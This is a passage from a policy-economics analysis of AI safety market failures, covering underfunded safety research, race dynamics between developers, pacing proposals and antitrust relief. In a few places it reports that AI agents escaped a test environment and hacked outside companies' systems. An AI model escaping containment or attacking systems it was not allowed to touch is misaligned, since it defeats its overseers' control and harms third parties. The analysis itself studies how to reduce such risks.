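Suppose in the numerical example someone could develop a new safety method for $400 million. Any developer that used it would get, at no further cost, the protection that now takes $150 million of safety spending. Five developers would save $750 million in total, $350 million more than the method costs. But a developer that paid the full $400 million itself would save only $150 million and lose $250 million overall, so none would fund it.

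Safety research is worth less to a developer that pays for less of the harm to outsiders. A saving of $150 million assumes that each developer would otherwise have spent that much on precautions. A developer with $20 billion of exposure spends only $50 million, and the method would save it $100 million by eliminating that spending and reducing its expected payments by another $50 million. A developer with no exposure spends nothing and would save nothing. Five such developers would have no financial reason to fund the method, even together, although using it would cut expected harm by $1.5 billion per model.

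Trout argues that real developers have similar incentives. Algorithms and other intangible assets spread to rivals more easily than machines or buildings. Research is also largely a fixed cost that a company pays before it knows what it will sell, and competition leaves each company with fewer sales to recover that cost.

Trout expects both effects to be strongest for exploratory research, such as work on how to safely use a model that its operators do not trust. He is less worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Developers have refined RLHF extensively without needing a subsidy, because it makes their products better.

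The evidence for Trout's argument is mostly indirect. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that research by US companies was worth at least twice as much to society as to the companies that paid for it. But their estimate is an average across all kinds of research, and research that makes AI more capable also benefits rivals, so the estimate does not show that safety research is worse funded than other research.

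Studies of pollution control are closer to the question, but Trout reports that they conflict. One found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it. Rivalry can also cause too much research if a company expects the results to win customers from its competitors. An agency could cite the theory with some confidence, but it would have little direct evidence about AI developers.

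### The case that developers will pay anyway

Product safety often pays for itself, because accidents reduce a company's sales and damage its reputation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make this point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, but expect companies to underinvest in safety that benefits people who are not their customers, as most protection against catastrophe would.

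Tomei, Jain and Franklin are more optimistic about private money in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025). They argue that uncertainty about AI risk keeps large companies from adopting AI, so developers, insurers and investors can all profit by reducing that uncertainty. They calculate that 1 percent of the assets held by hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds is about $330 billion. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, then the main charitable funder of AI safety, gave the field $46 million in 2023.

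The comparison is misleading as a guide to research funding. Investors want a return, and a method anyone may copy does not provide one. They would more likely fund insurance, audits and reliable products, which companies can charge for. Tomei and colleagues themselves do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

Developers also publish research voluntarily. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of RLHF in 2017, and their rivals now use methods derived from it. Publishing can attract good researchers, and developers share an interest in avoiding an accident that would turn the public against all of them. Trout compares this shared interest to that of US nuclear plant operators, who after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident set up an institute that inspects plants, does research and collects the best safety practices.

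Many experts think companies and countries could share more safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest" for them, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including some from frontier developers. They expect that sharing much of what researchers learn would put participants at little or no competitive disadvantage.

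But sharing a finished method is much cheaper than paying to invent one. In the numerical example, a developer that already had the $400 million method might gladly publish it, yet no developer would have paid for it. Voluntary publication is therefore better evidence that developers will share their research than that they will do enough of it. The most important question is how much of the necessary research they would do anyway to improve their products. Trout thinks the mix of incremental and exploratory work that safety will require is still unclear, and a subsidy is much easier to justify if most of that work is exploratory.

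### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 70 percent of the 1,329 who answered a question on AI safety research thought society should prioritize it more than it currently did.

Support for prioritizing safety appears to have grown. In a 2016 survey, 47 percent of respondents wanted safety prioritized more. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68 percent in a similar survey, but cautions that different definitions of safety may explain part of the increase.

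Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The invitations described the subject vaguely so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be more likely to respond, and checks for bias found no large effect. Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly, as any AI-related work aimed mainly at reducing risk, including policy research and, for some respondents, work on biased models.

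A larger problem for an agency is that respondents did not have to say what they would give up for more safety research. In the same survey, 54 percent of respondents who read a description of the problem of getting an advanced AI system to do what people want called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The survey also had no questions about who should pay or why current efforts fall short. It supports the claim that experts want more safety research, but it does not show that markets are the reason they lack it.

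### Who pays now

Charitable funding has grown quickly since the survey. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Single funders now give more than that, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest of rough and partly overlapping figures. Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million to reducing AI risk in 2025, and its running total rose by another $177 million in the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion in 2026, though AI safety is only one of its causes.

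The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it has approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $52 million of this depends on its hiring success and computing needs. Resolution hopes to put rigorous research on a more even footing with the work at frontier developers.

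The public funding for which figures exist is smaller. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems follow their operators' intentions. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, including money from partners. One partner is the AI developer OpenAI, whose *Advancing independent research AI alignment* announced a grant of about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service.

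US agencies support some relevant research but do not report a single total for it. Developers, who may well be the largest funders, do not publish comparable accounts of their spending on safety research, so nobody can say with confidence how much money the field receives.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety may grow. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes, and asks how much of it could reach AI safety and be used well. The model is speculative, but it is worth asking whether the money could be used well, because the field could run short of capable researchers before money. An agency would have to include expected donations in its baseline.

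### Grants, tax credits and prizes

The simplest remedy in the numerical example is for the government to pay $400 million for the method and publish it. Taxes discourage some useful activity, so the 1992 edition of OMB's Circular A-94 adds 25 cents per dollar, which raises the cost to $500 million. That is still less than the $750 million developers would save. But research can fail, and if the project had less than a two-in-three chance of success, its expected benefits would not cover its cost unless the method also protected outsiders whom developers had been ignoring.

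Officials have to decide which projects to fund. *Expert Survey* (2025) could help, since it rates 105 areas of technical research by importance and by how likely researchers are to make progress. Grants also suit universities and nonprofits, which have no product to sell.

A tax credit leaves the choice of project to the company. Trout cites tax incentive proposals from the law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel and from Americans for Responsible Innovation. In the example, a developer acting alone would need a credit of at least $250 million, or 62.5 percent of the cost. The existing federal research credit covers at most 20 percent of a company's spending above a base amount. A developer that is losing money may have no tax bill to reduce. Unless the credit required publication, developers could also keep their results secret and repeat each other's work.

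Companies would also have a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety research. China gives tax cuts to companies whose research spending passes a threshold, and Zhao Chen and three other economists estimated in 2021 that about a quarter of the resulting increase in reported research spending was relabeled. Safety research is defined more vaguely than research in general, so relabeling could be a bigger problem there.

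With a prize, the government pays only for success, but it has to be able to recognize success. In 2025 the Defense Department's research agency awarded $4 million to the winner of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The organizers had planted flaws in the software, so they could count how many each system found. A general method for keeping AI under control would be harder to score. A prize also leaves researchers with the risk of failure. If the $400 million method had a 50 percent chance of success, an outside laboratory would need an $800 million prize to break even on average.

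### Sharing the cost among developers

Some research needs computers or secure access to models that few universities have. A shared testing facility could provide both, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list secure testing infrastructure among their research priorities. The facility could charge its users because it can turn away those who don't pay, so it may need public money only to get started. Outside researchers who plan to publish should probably pay less than developers testing a product.

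Developers could also fund the method through a joint research venture. If all five joined, each would pay $80 million and net $70 million. But a developer that stayed out would get the published method free and net $150 million. Three members would be enough, at about $133 million each, but if only two joined, both would lose money. Each developer would therefore prefer to be one of the two that stay out while the other three pay, so the venture might never begin.

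The venture could restrict the method to its members. That would give everyone a reason to join, but it would deny protection to any developer left outside, even though sharing the method with one more user costs nothing.

Such ventures can raise or lower research spending. In a 1988 model by Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, which Trout cites, coordination leads two competitors to spend more on cost-cutting research if more than half of each one's gains spill over to the other, and less if spillovers are smaller. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that Sematech, a subsidized research group of US chip makers, led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. The members may have stopped duplicating each other's work, or they may simply have done less research. AI developers would also have to keep a venture within antitrust law.

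The developer-owned insurer that Trout favors would gain from any research that reduced its payouts, whichever developer used the results, so it would in effect force developers into a joint venture. US car insurers already fund an institute that rates vehicles in crash tests and studies safer designs. Trout calls such cooperation among insurers exceptional, and he doubts that an AI insurer would pay for speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on the models it covered. Public grants would still have to fund that work.

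Mandatory sharing has a different effect because it spreads methods that already exist. Suppose a developer could spend $120 million to invent a method that would save it $150 million. It would do so without help. But if a law made it give the method to four rivals, their costs could fall as much as its own, and the method would give it no advantage over them. The developer might then decide not to invent it. A duty to share warnings about failures discourages research less, since developers discover many failures during ordinary work.

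Tomei and colleagues note that patents are the usual compromise, giving an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the details. In the example, a developer with a perfectly enforced patent could charge each of four rivals almost $150 million and easily recover its $400 million. But mathematical techniques are hard to patent, and it is even harder to tell whether a rival has used one inside a private training run.

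### Research that also makes AI more capable

Some safety research helps developers build more powerful models. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022, OpenAI researchers found that people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. RLHF made models better at following instructions and much easier to sell.

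A subsidy for safety research could fail to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a method halves the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400, but also makes models so much more useful that developers release twice as many. The total risk stays about the same. People would still benefit from the extra models, but an agency could not justify the subsidy as protection against catastrophe.

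The objection is strongest for research that developers already have good reason to fund, which also tends to fail the public-good tests. An agency that refused to subsidize product improvements would therefore avoid much of the problem. It would still face hard cases, because exploratory work on how models reason could also help people build better models.

Grant reviewers could ask whether a method makes a model safer than an equally capable model without it. This comparison matters because, as *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found, scores on many safety tests rise as models become more generally capable. Thinking Machines wants research on whether training can improve a model's ability to defend computer systems while barely improving its ability to attack them. Until researchers know how far that is possible, funders will sometimes have to guess whether a project will achieve it.

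### Appropriations or a rule

If underfunded research is the main problem, the usual remedy is a budget decision, because an agency cannot create a tax credit or spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The George W. Bush administration's *Economic Report of the President* (2003), published the same year as Circular A-4, likewise distinguished regulation from the government's role in providing goods that private companies cannot profitably produce. A license or a disclosure duty would not pay for research, so an agency that justified either one on that ground would be using the wrong tool for the market failure.

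A law that made developers pay could still make sense if Congress would not use general tax revenue, or if it thought the industry that creates the risk should bear the cost. There are precedents in farming, such as the $1 that US cattle producers must pay into a research and promotion fund for each animal they sell. A similar charge of $80 million on each of the five developers would pay for the $400 million method, and none of them could opt out.

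Requiring each developer to spend $80 million on its own research would be worse. It could produce five separate programs, none large enough to develop the method, and each company would have an incentive to count work it was already doing toward the requirement. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues have called for large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A law based on that idea would need a precise definition of safety research and someone to check the accounts. It would work best for research that only the developer can do, such as studying an unreleased model that it cannot safely share. Either kind of mandate would almost certainly need a new statute.

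Paying for research also does not ensure that anyone uses it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt good practices. In the example, the new method is free to use, but a real one might take months to apply. A developer with no exposure would have no financial reason to accept that delay, especially if a rival was about to release a model.

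## Competitive races that penalize caution

Under race dynamics, a developer may take too little care and release a model too early because waiting would send its customers to a rival. This can happen even if the developer understands the danger, has the methods to reduce it and expects to pay for every dollar of harm.

### Two developers and a delayed launch

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model like the one in the numerical example, and each would pay the full $200 billion if its own model caused a catastrophe. With no rival, each would spend $150 million on safety. But raising safety spending from $50 million to $150 million also delays the launch, and a developer that launches after its rival loses $600 million in sales to that rival. If both delay, neither loses sales. The table shows one developer's cost in millions of dollars, including safety spending, expected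 harm, and sales lost or gained.

| | Rival spends $150 | Rival spends $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer spends $150 | $650 | $1,250 |
| Developer spends $50 | $450 | $1,050 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a developer saves $200 million by spending only $50 million, whatever its rival does. Both therefore spend $50 million, and each ends up with a cost of $1,050 million when it could have had $650 million.

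The $600 million is a transfer, because one developer gains what the other loses. It is therefore not part of the total cost to society, which is $1,300 million if both are careful, $1,700 million if only one is, and $2,100 million if neither is. The example counts lost sales as lost profit and leaves out what users lose by waiting for a better model.

If delay cost no sales, both developers would spend $150 million, so the race causes the whole shortfall. But greater care saves each developer $400 million overall, so losing less than that in sales would not change its decision.

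The race also doesn't change the decision of a developer with less than $40 billion of exposure, which would not spend $150 million even without a rival. An agency that cites a race as the market failure therefore has to show that developers would be more careful if their rivals were too.

### Putting the race into the Circular's terms

An agency would have stronger grounds for regulating the race if it pointed to the $500 million of extra expected harm from each model. If developers pay for only part of that harm, the rest falls on the public, and the race makes an ordinary externality worse. Each developer's early launch also makes caution $600 million more expensive for its rival, but that is a pecuniary externality, which economists do not treat as inefficient in itself. Every company that improves its product takes sales from someone.

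The race may fit better as a collective action problem, which Askell and colleagues define as one where everyone would gain from cooperating but each expects to gain more by not cooperating. The common property resources that the Circular lists under externalities often pose this problem. In the early 1990s, regulators limited Alaska's halibut catch by opening the fishery for only two or three days a year. Boats raced for the fish, and crews went out in dangerous weather because anyone who stayed in port lost a share of the catch. In 1995 regulators gave each owner a fixed share. The season grew to about eight months, and the Coast Guard had fewer boats to rescue. An agency could argue that AI developers compete for customers similarly, though it could hardly give each developer a fixed share of the market.

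There may also be no market failure. Companies hurry partly because customers want better models sooner. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem, but one that mostly benefits customers. Antitrust law exists partly to keep companies from agreeing to end price wars. The agency therefore has to show that a slower pace would benefit the public, not only that developers would all prefer it.

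### Why more rivals or more information can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

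Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time, so the added risk is ε/*n*. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so loses less by making its own victory dangerous.

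If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to 1, so a close race is dangerous. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, in which the range of capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
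|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

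These results complicate the case for disclosure. If a rule revealed how capable each developer's unreleased models were, a leader could learn that a rival was close behind. But the model covers only information about capability, and its teams cannot make agreements. Information about safety could have the opposite effect if developers could use it to check that their rivals were keeping a promise.

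The model also assumes a single winner and a finish line. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that companies entering a market later often do better because they can learn from the leader. If being first is worth little, companies have less reason to cut back on safety to get there.

### When rivals can cooperate

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation on safety more likely:

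- each company trusts the others to cooperate;
- all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not;
- a company gains little by taking advantage of the others' caution;
- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

In the two-developer example, trust alone would not help, because a developer certain that its rival would wait could still save $200 million by rushing. But suppose a developer that rushed while its rival waited would lose $250 million because customers and officials singled it out. Rushing against a rival that waited would then cost $700 million, and waiting would cost $650 million. A developer would wait if it thought there was more than an 80 percent chance that its rival would too. Inspections and credible promises could then give it that confidence.

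Cooperation is also easier when companies compete repeatedly. Suppose two developers agree to be careful on every model, and each will abandon caution for good if the other cheats. Cheating gains a developer $200 million once and costs it $400 million on every later model. Cooperating pays as long as the developer values its next release at least a third as much as the current one. A startup close to bankruptcy might value it less, as might a company that expects one model to settle the race.

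Askell and colleagues compare two attempts at self-regulation. The US chemical industry's Responsible Care program was less successful than the institute that nuclear plant operators set up after Three Mile Island. They suggest this may be because the institute had an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could monitor it and impose real penalties. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by launching early, don't race to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the minimum level of safety.

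### Evidence that the race reduces safety work

Trout shows convincingly that competition is intense. By his figures, investors in 2025 valued Anthropic at about 30 times its last annual revenue, OpenAI at about 75 times and xAI at about 800 times. In 2024, OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development, roughly 150 percent of its revenue. Trout adds that the leaders of these companies appear to believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI first may decide humanity's future.

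Trout's evidence that developers neglect safety as a result is thinner. He cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control AI smarter than people. A race could explain both, but so could overconfidence, since a company that thinks its model is safe has little reason to wait for the tests. Trout expects the neglect to be worst for rare disasters, since competition rewards fixes that customers notice, such as stopping a model from making things up.

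More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a July statement blaming "intense competitive pressure" for the inability of any single lab to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories know how their companies make decisions, but competition is also a more comfortable explanation for them than their employers' own choices.

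Frontier Voices' *Competition*, a page on an unsigned website, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which limited the models it would train. This is consistent with competitive pressure, but Anthropic may also have dropped the pledge because it no longer thought it was useful.

However, there is some evidence that companies take precautions despite competition. Several added safeguards to new models in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues describe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had to pause training after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked into at least two other companies. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) also describes a pause in the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, which the company said hurt its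 competitive position.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model from November to at least January. Investors did not punish the company, whose shares jumped (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), rising about 8 percent in early trading (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

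The share price is weak evidence against a race. Investors may have been relieved that a dangerous release was less likely, or they may have expected the rules Anthropic proposed the same day to slow its rivals. One day's trading cannot distinguish between these explanations. Better evidence would be whether customers left Anthropic during the pause, and whether developers generally shorten their safety tests when a rival is about to launch.

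### The pacing proposals of 2026

Signers of the July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes its request for an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

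Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the pace at which models improve. He wanted outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and later an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei said that some forms of coordination among companies were legally difficult and would need the government's support.

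In November he turned this into an outline for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. His plan has five parts:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block training or release.
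- Outside evaluators would have access like an employee's.
- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- Models that passed set capability thresholds would need matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei suggests an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research.

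Anthropic will accept a 14-day wait alone but wants 60 to 90 days for everyone, which looks like what a race would produce. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the company has a duty to slow down regardless of what its rivals do. He assumes that people might lose control after six more generations of models, so 14-day waits would add only 84 days. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Both figures hold only if nothing else speeds up during the waits.

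Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day as Amodei's outline. It calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first check would be of how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but has not said where the first threshold should be.

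Both companies therefore say that they would accept limits if their rivals were bound too, as the two-developer example would lead one to expect. But a company that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up would say the same. Their support for a specific bill, with penalties that applied to them, would be better evidence that they mean it.

### Safety floors, waiting periods and antitrust relief

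A minimum safety standard removes the cheaper option. If a law required both developers to spend $150 million, both would delay and neither would lose sales to the other, and society would save $800 million across the two models. The law could instead fine a developer more than $200 million for launching without the required precautions. If regulators caught only half the violations, the fine would have to exceed $400 million.

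A waiting period for launches removes the benefit of speed without requiring developers to take any care. The table compares it with a minimum standard of care and with a private agreement that the developers can enforce.

| Arrangement | Safety spending if each developer pays for all harm | Safety spending if each has $20 billion of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $50 million | $50 million |
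| Safety floor of $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Same launch delay for both | $150 million | $50 million |
| Enforceable private agreement | $150 million | $50 million, because neither developer wants to agree on more |

The floor works in both columns, while the other two arrangements work only if developers already have enough reason to be careful. Amodei seems to recognize this problem, since he wants regulation in addition to existing liability (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But an agency can set a floor only if it knows which precautions work. A waiting period requires less knowledge, and developers could use the time to find problems that nobody had thought to address in a standard.

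The example leaves out the cost of waiting. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day. If the extra value of a new model to its users equaled 10 percent of that revenue, each day's delay would cost them about $14 million, and a delay of more than 29 days would cost more than the $400 million that greater care saves on each model. If the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion instead of $200 billion, the same precautions would save $4.9 billion and justify a much longer wait. Amodei's waiting period would affect users mainly by slowing the arrival of later models, since it would not directly delay a release.

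Antitrust relief would allow developers to make the agreement themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents cooperation among the labs as a possible route to safe development. It points to OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI can legally make that promise alone, but an agreement between rivals on when to release products may violate antitrust law.

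The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions rarely excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss prices with clients until the clients had chosen an engineer. They argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Act. AI developers that privately agreed to delay their models would risk losing in court for the same reason. They can, however, jointly ask Congress for a law that delays everyone, because courts generally protect lobbying from antitrust claims.

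On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need evidence that the companies made commitments to one another. Even a weak case could make companies' lawyers less willing to let them discuss safety with rivals. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

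Developers might not need a new antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is unclear whether the power would cover an agreement to slow AI development.

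Relief would remove a legal obstacle to cooperation but would not stop cheating. In the example, each developer would still gain $200 million by breaking the agreement. Relief is most useful for things developers already want to do, such as warning one another about a failure.

### The "excessive competition" precedent

Companies have asked for protection from too much competition before, and Breyer's work on airlines shows how such protection can hurt consumers. Congress put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1935 and created what became the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938, both partly because it feared destructive competition. Between 1950 and 1974, the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service and approved none. Flights within California, which the Board did not control, cost roughly half as much as similar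 flights between states.

Truckers also received antitrust relief in 1948, when Congress overrode President Truman's veto and let them set rates together. Congress removed most controls on airlines in 1978 and on trucking in 1980, and prices generally fell.

The history is a strong argument against letting developers agree on prices or decide who may compete, but a weaker one against minimum safety standards. The rate of fatal airline accidents continued to fall after deregulation, although some critics had predicted that airlines would neglect maintenance. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its separate authority over safety, so airlines competed on fares while meeting the same safety rules.

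A waiting period falls between the two. Like the Board's controls, it restricts what companies may offer and when, but it does not choose the competitors or set their prices. An agency proposing one would need evidence that it reduced danger to the public. Evidence of higher profits for developers would not be enough, because those profits would look the same as the "stability" that airlines once wanted.

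### Who gains from a slower race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

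It is hard to tell whether the plan would protect the leading companies. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most startups would face no new duties. A company that caught up would have to pay for testing, evaluators and security, which would be easier for OpenAI than for a new rival. A fixed safety cost of $150 million is less than half a percent of OpenAI's annual revenue but could be several years' revenue for a startup. On the other hand, the developer with the best model would have to wait while its competitors closed the gap.

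Safety and competition policy can conflict. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less risk in their model. Antitrust officials would worry that the merged company could charge more and innovate less, and the Circular's warning about market power would apply. A minimum safety standard can reduce the risk without reducing the number of developers, provided that officials, not the leading companies, decide what it requires and who has met it.

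### Rivals that a US rule cannot bind

Axios reports that US developers and policymakers fear a US-only slowdown would give China the lead. In the two-developer example, suppose a US floor binds one developer and the other is a foreign company that ignores it. The US developer spends another $100 million, prevents $500 million of expected harm and loses $600 million in sales to the foreign company. The world still gains $400 million. But the 2003 Circular tells agencies to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, so the lost sales count as a cost rather than a transfer. The United States would be $200 million worse off, even if every potential victim lived there.

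The floor would still benefit the country if less than two-thirds of the lost sales went abroad. A US law can cover foreign developers that sell in the United States, just as imported cars must meet US safety standards, but it can do little about sales in other countries or models that anyone can download. If customers moved to a more dangerous foreign model, the rule could raise the total risk. The example leaves out this possibility because its risk does not depend on how many people use a model.

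Amodei thinks the United States has room to take reasonable precautions. But he also says, in Parekh's summary, that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Two 90-day waiting periods could use up half of a twelve-month lead or all of a six-month one.

He therefore also wants tighter export controls, to slow Chinese developers. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Export controls could make the United States safer by lengthening its lead, but they could also increase enmity, and the model does not show which effect would be larger.

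## Showing that the failure is significant and that a federal rule would help

Economic models can show how a race, or any other market failure, might lead developers to take too little care. An agency also has to show that the failure is significant, that a rule would do more good than harm, and that a federal rule would work better than lawsuits, antitrust enforcement or state law. It would have to do this without the most important number, the chance of an AI catastrophe, because nobody can measure it.

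### The evidence each diagnosis needs

| Diagnosis | What an agency would need to show | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Outsiders would bear much of the loss, and courts could not make the developer pay for it | Strong on the existence of a gap, weak on its size |
| Poor information | Developers knew important facts that others lacked and could have acted on | Growing, but mostly from incidents and press reports |
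| Underfunded safety research | Useful projects exist that no developer would pay for | Good theory, almost no data on developers' spending |
| Competitive races | Developers cut precautions when a rival is close | Statements from insiders, and mixed behavior |

The case for an externality is the strongest because it depends least on what developers know or intend. An agency could compare the cost of a plausible disaster with what the developer could pay and what victims could prove in court. Developers themselves say such a disaster is possible. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that the harm is likely.

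Basu also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had facts that regulators and the public lacked. But its executives went ahead despite knowing those facts, so overconfidence or fear of rivals may explain more of what happened than secrecy does.

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that regulators should name the precise market failure and explain why market incentives make it worse. They add that a failure may shrink without any rule. For example, companies that compete to sell coding assistants have a commercial reason to build models that follow instructions, which could also make the models easier to control.

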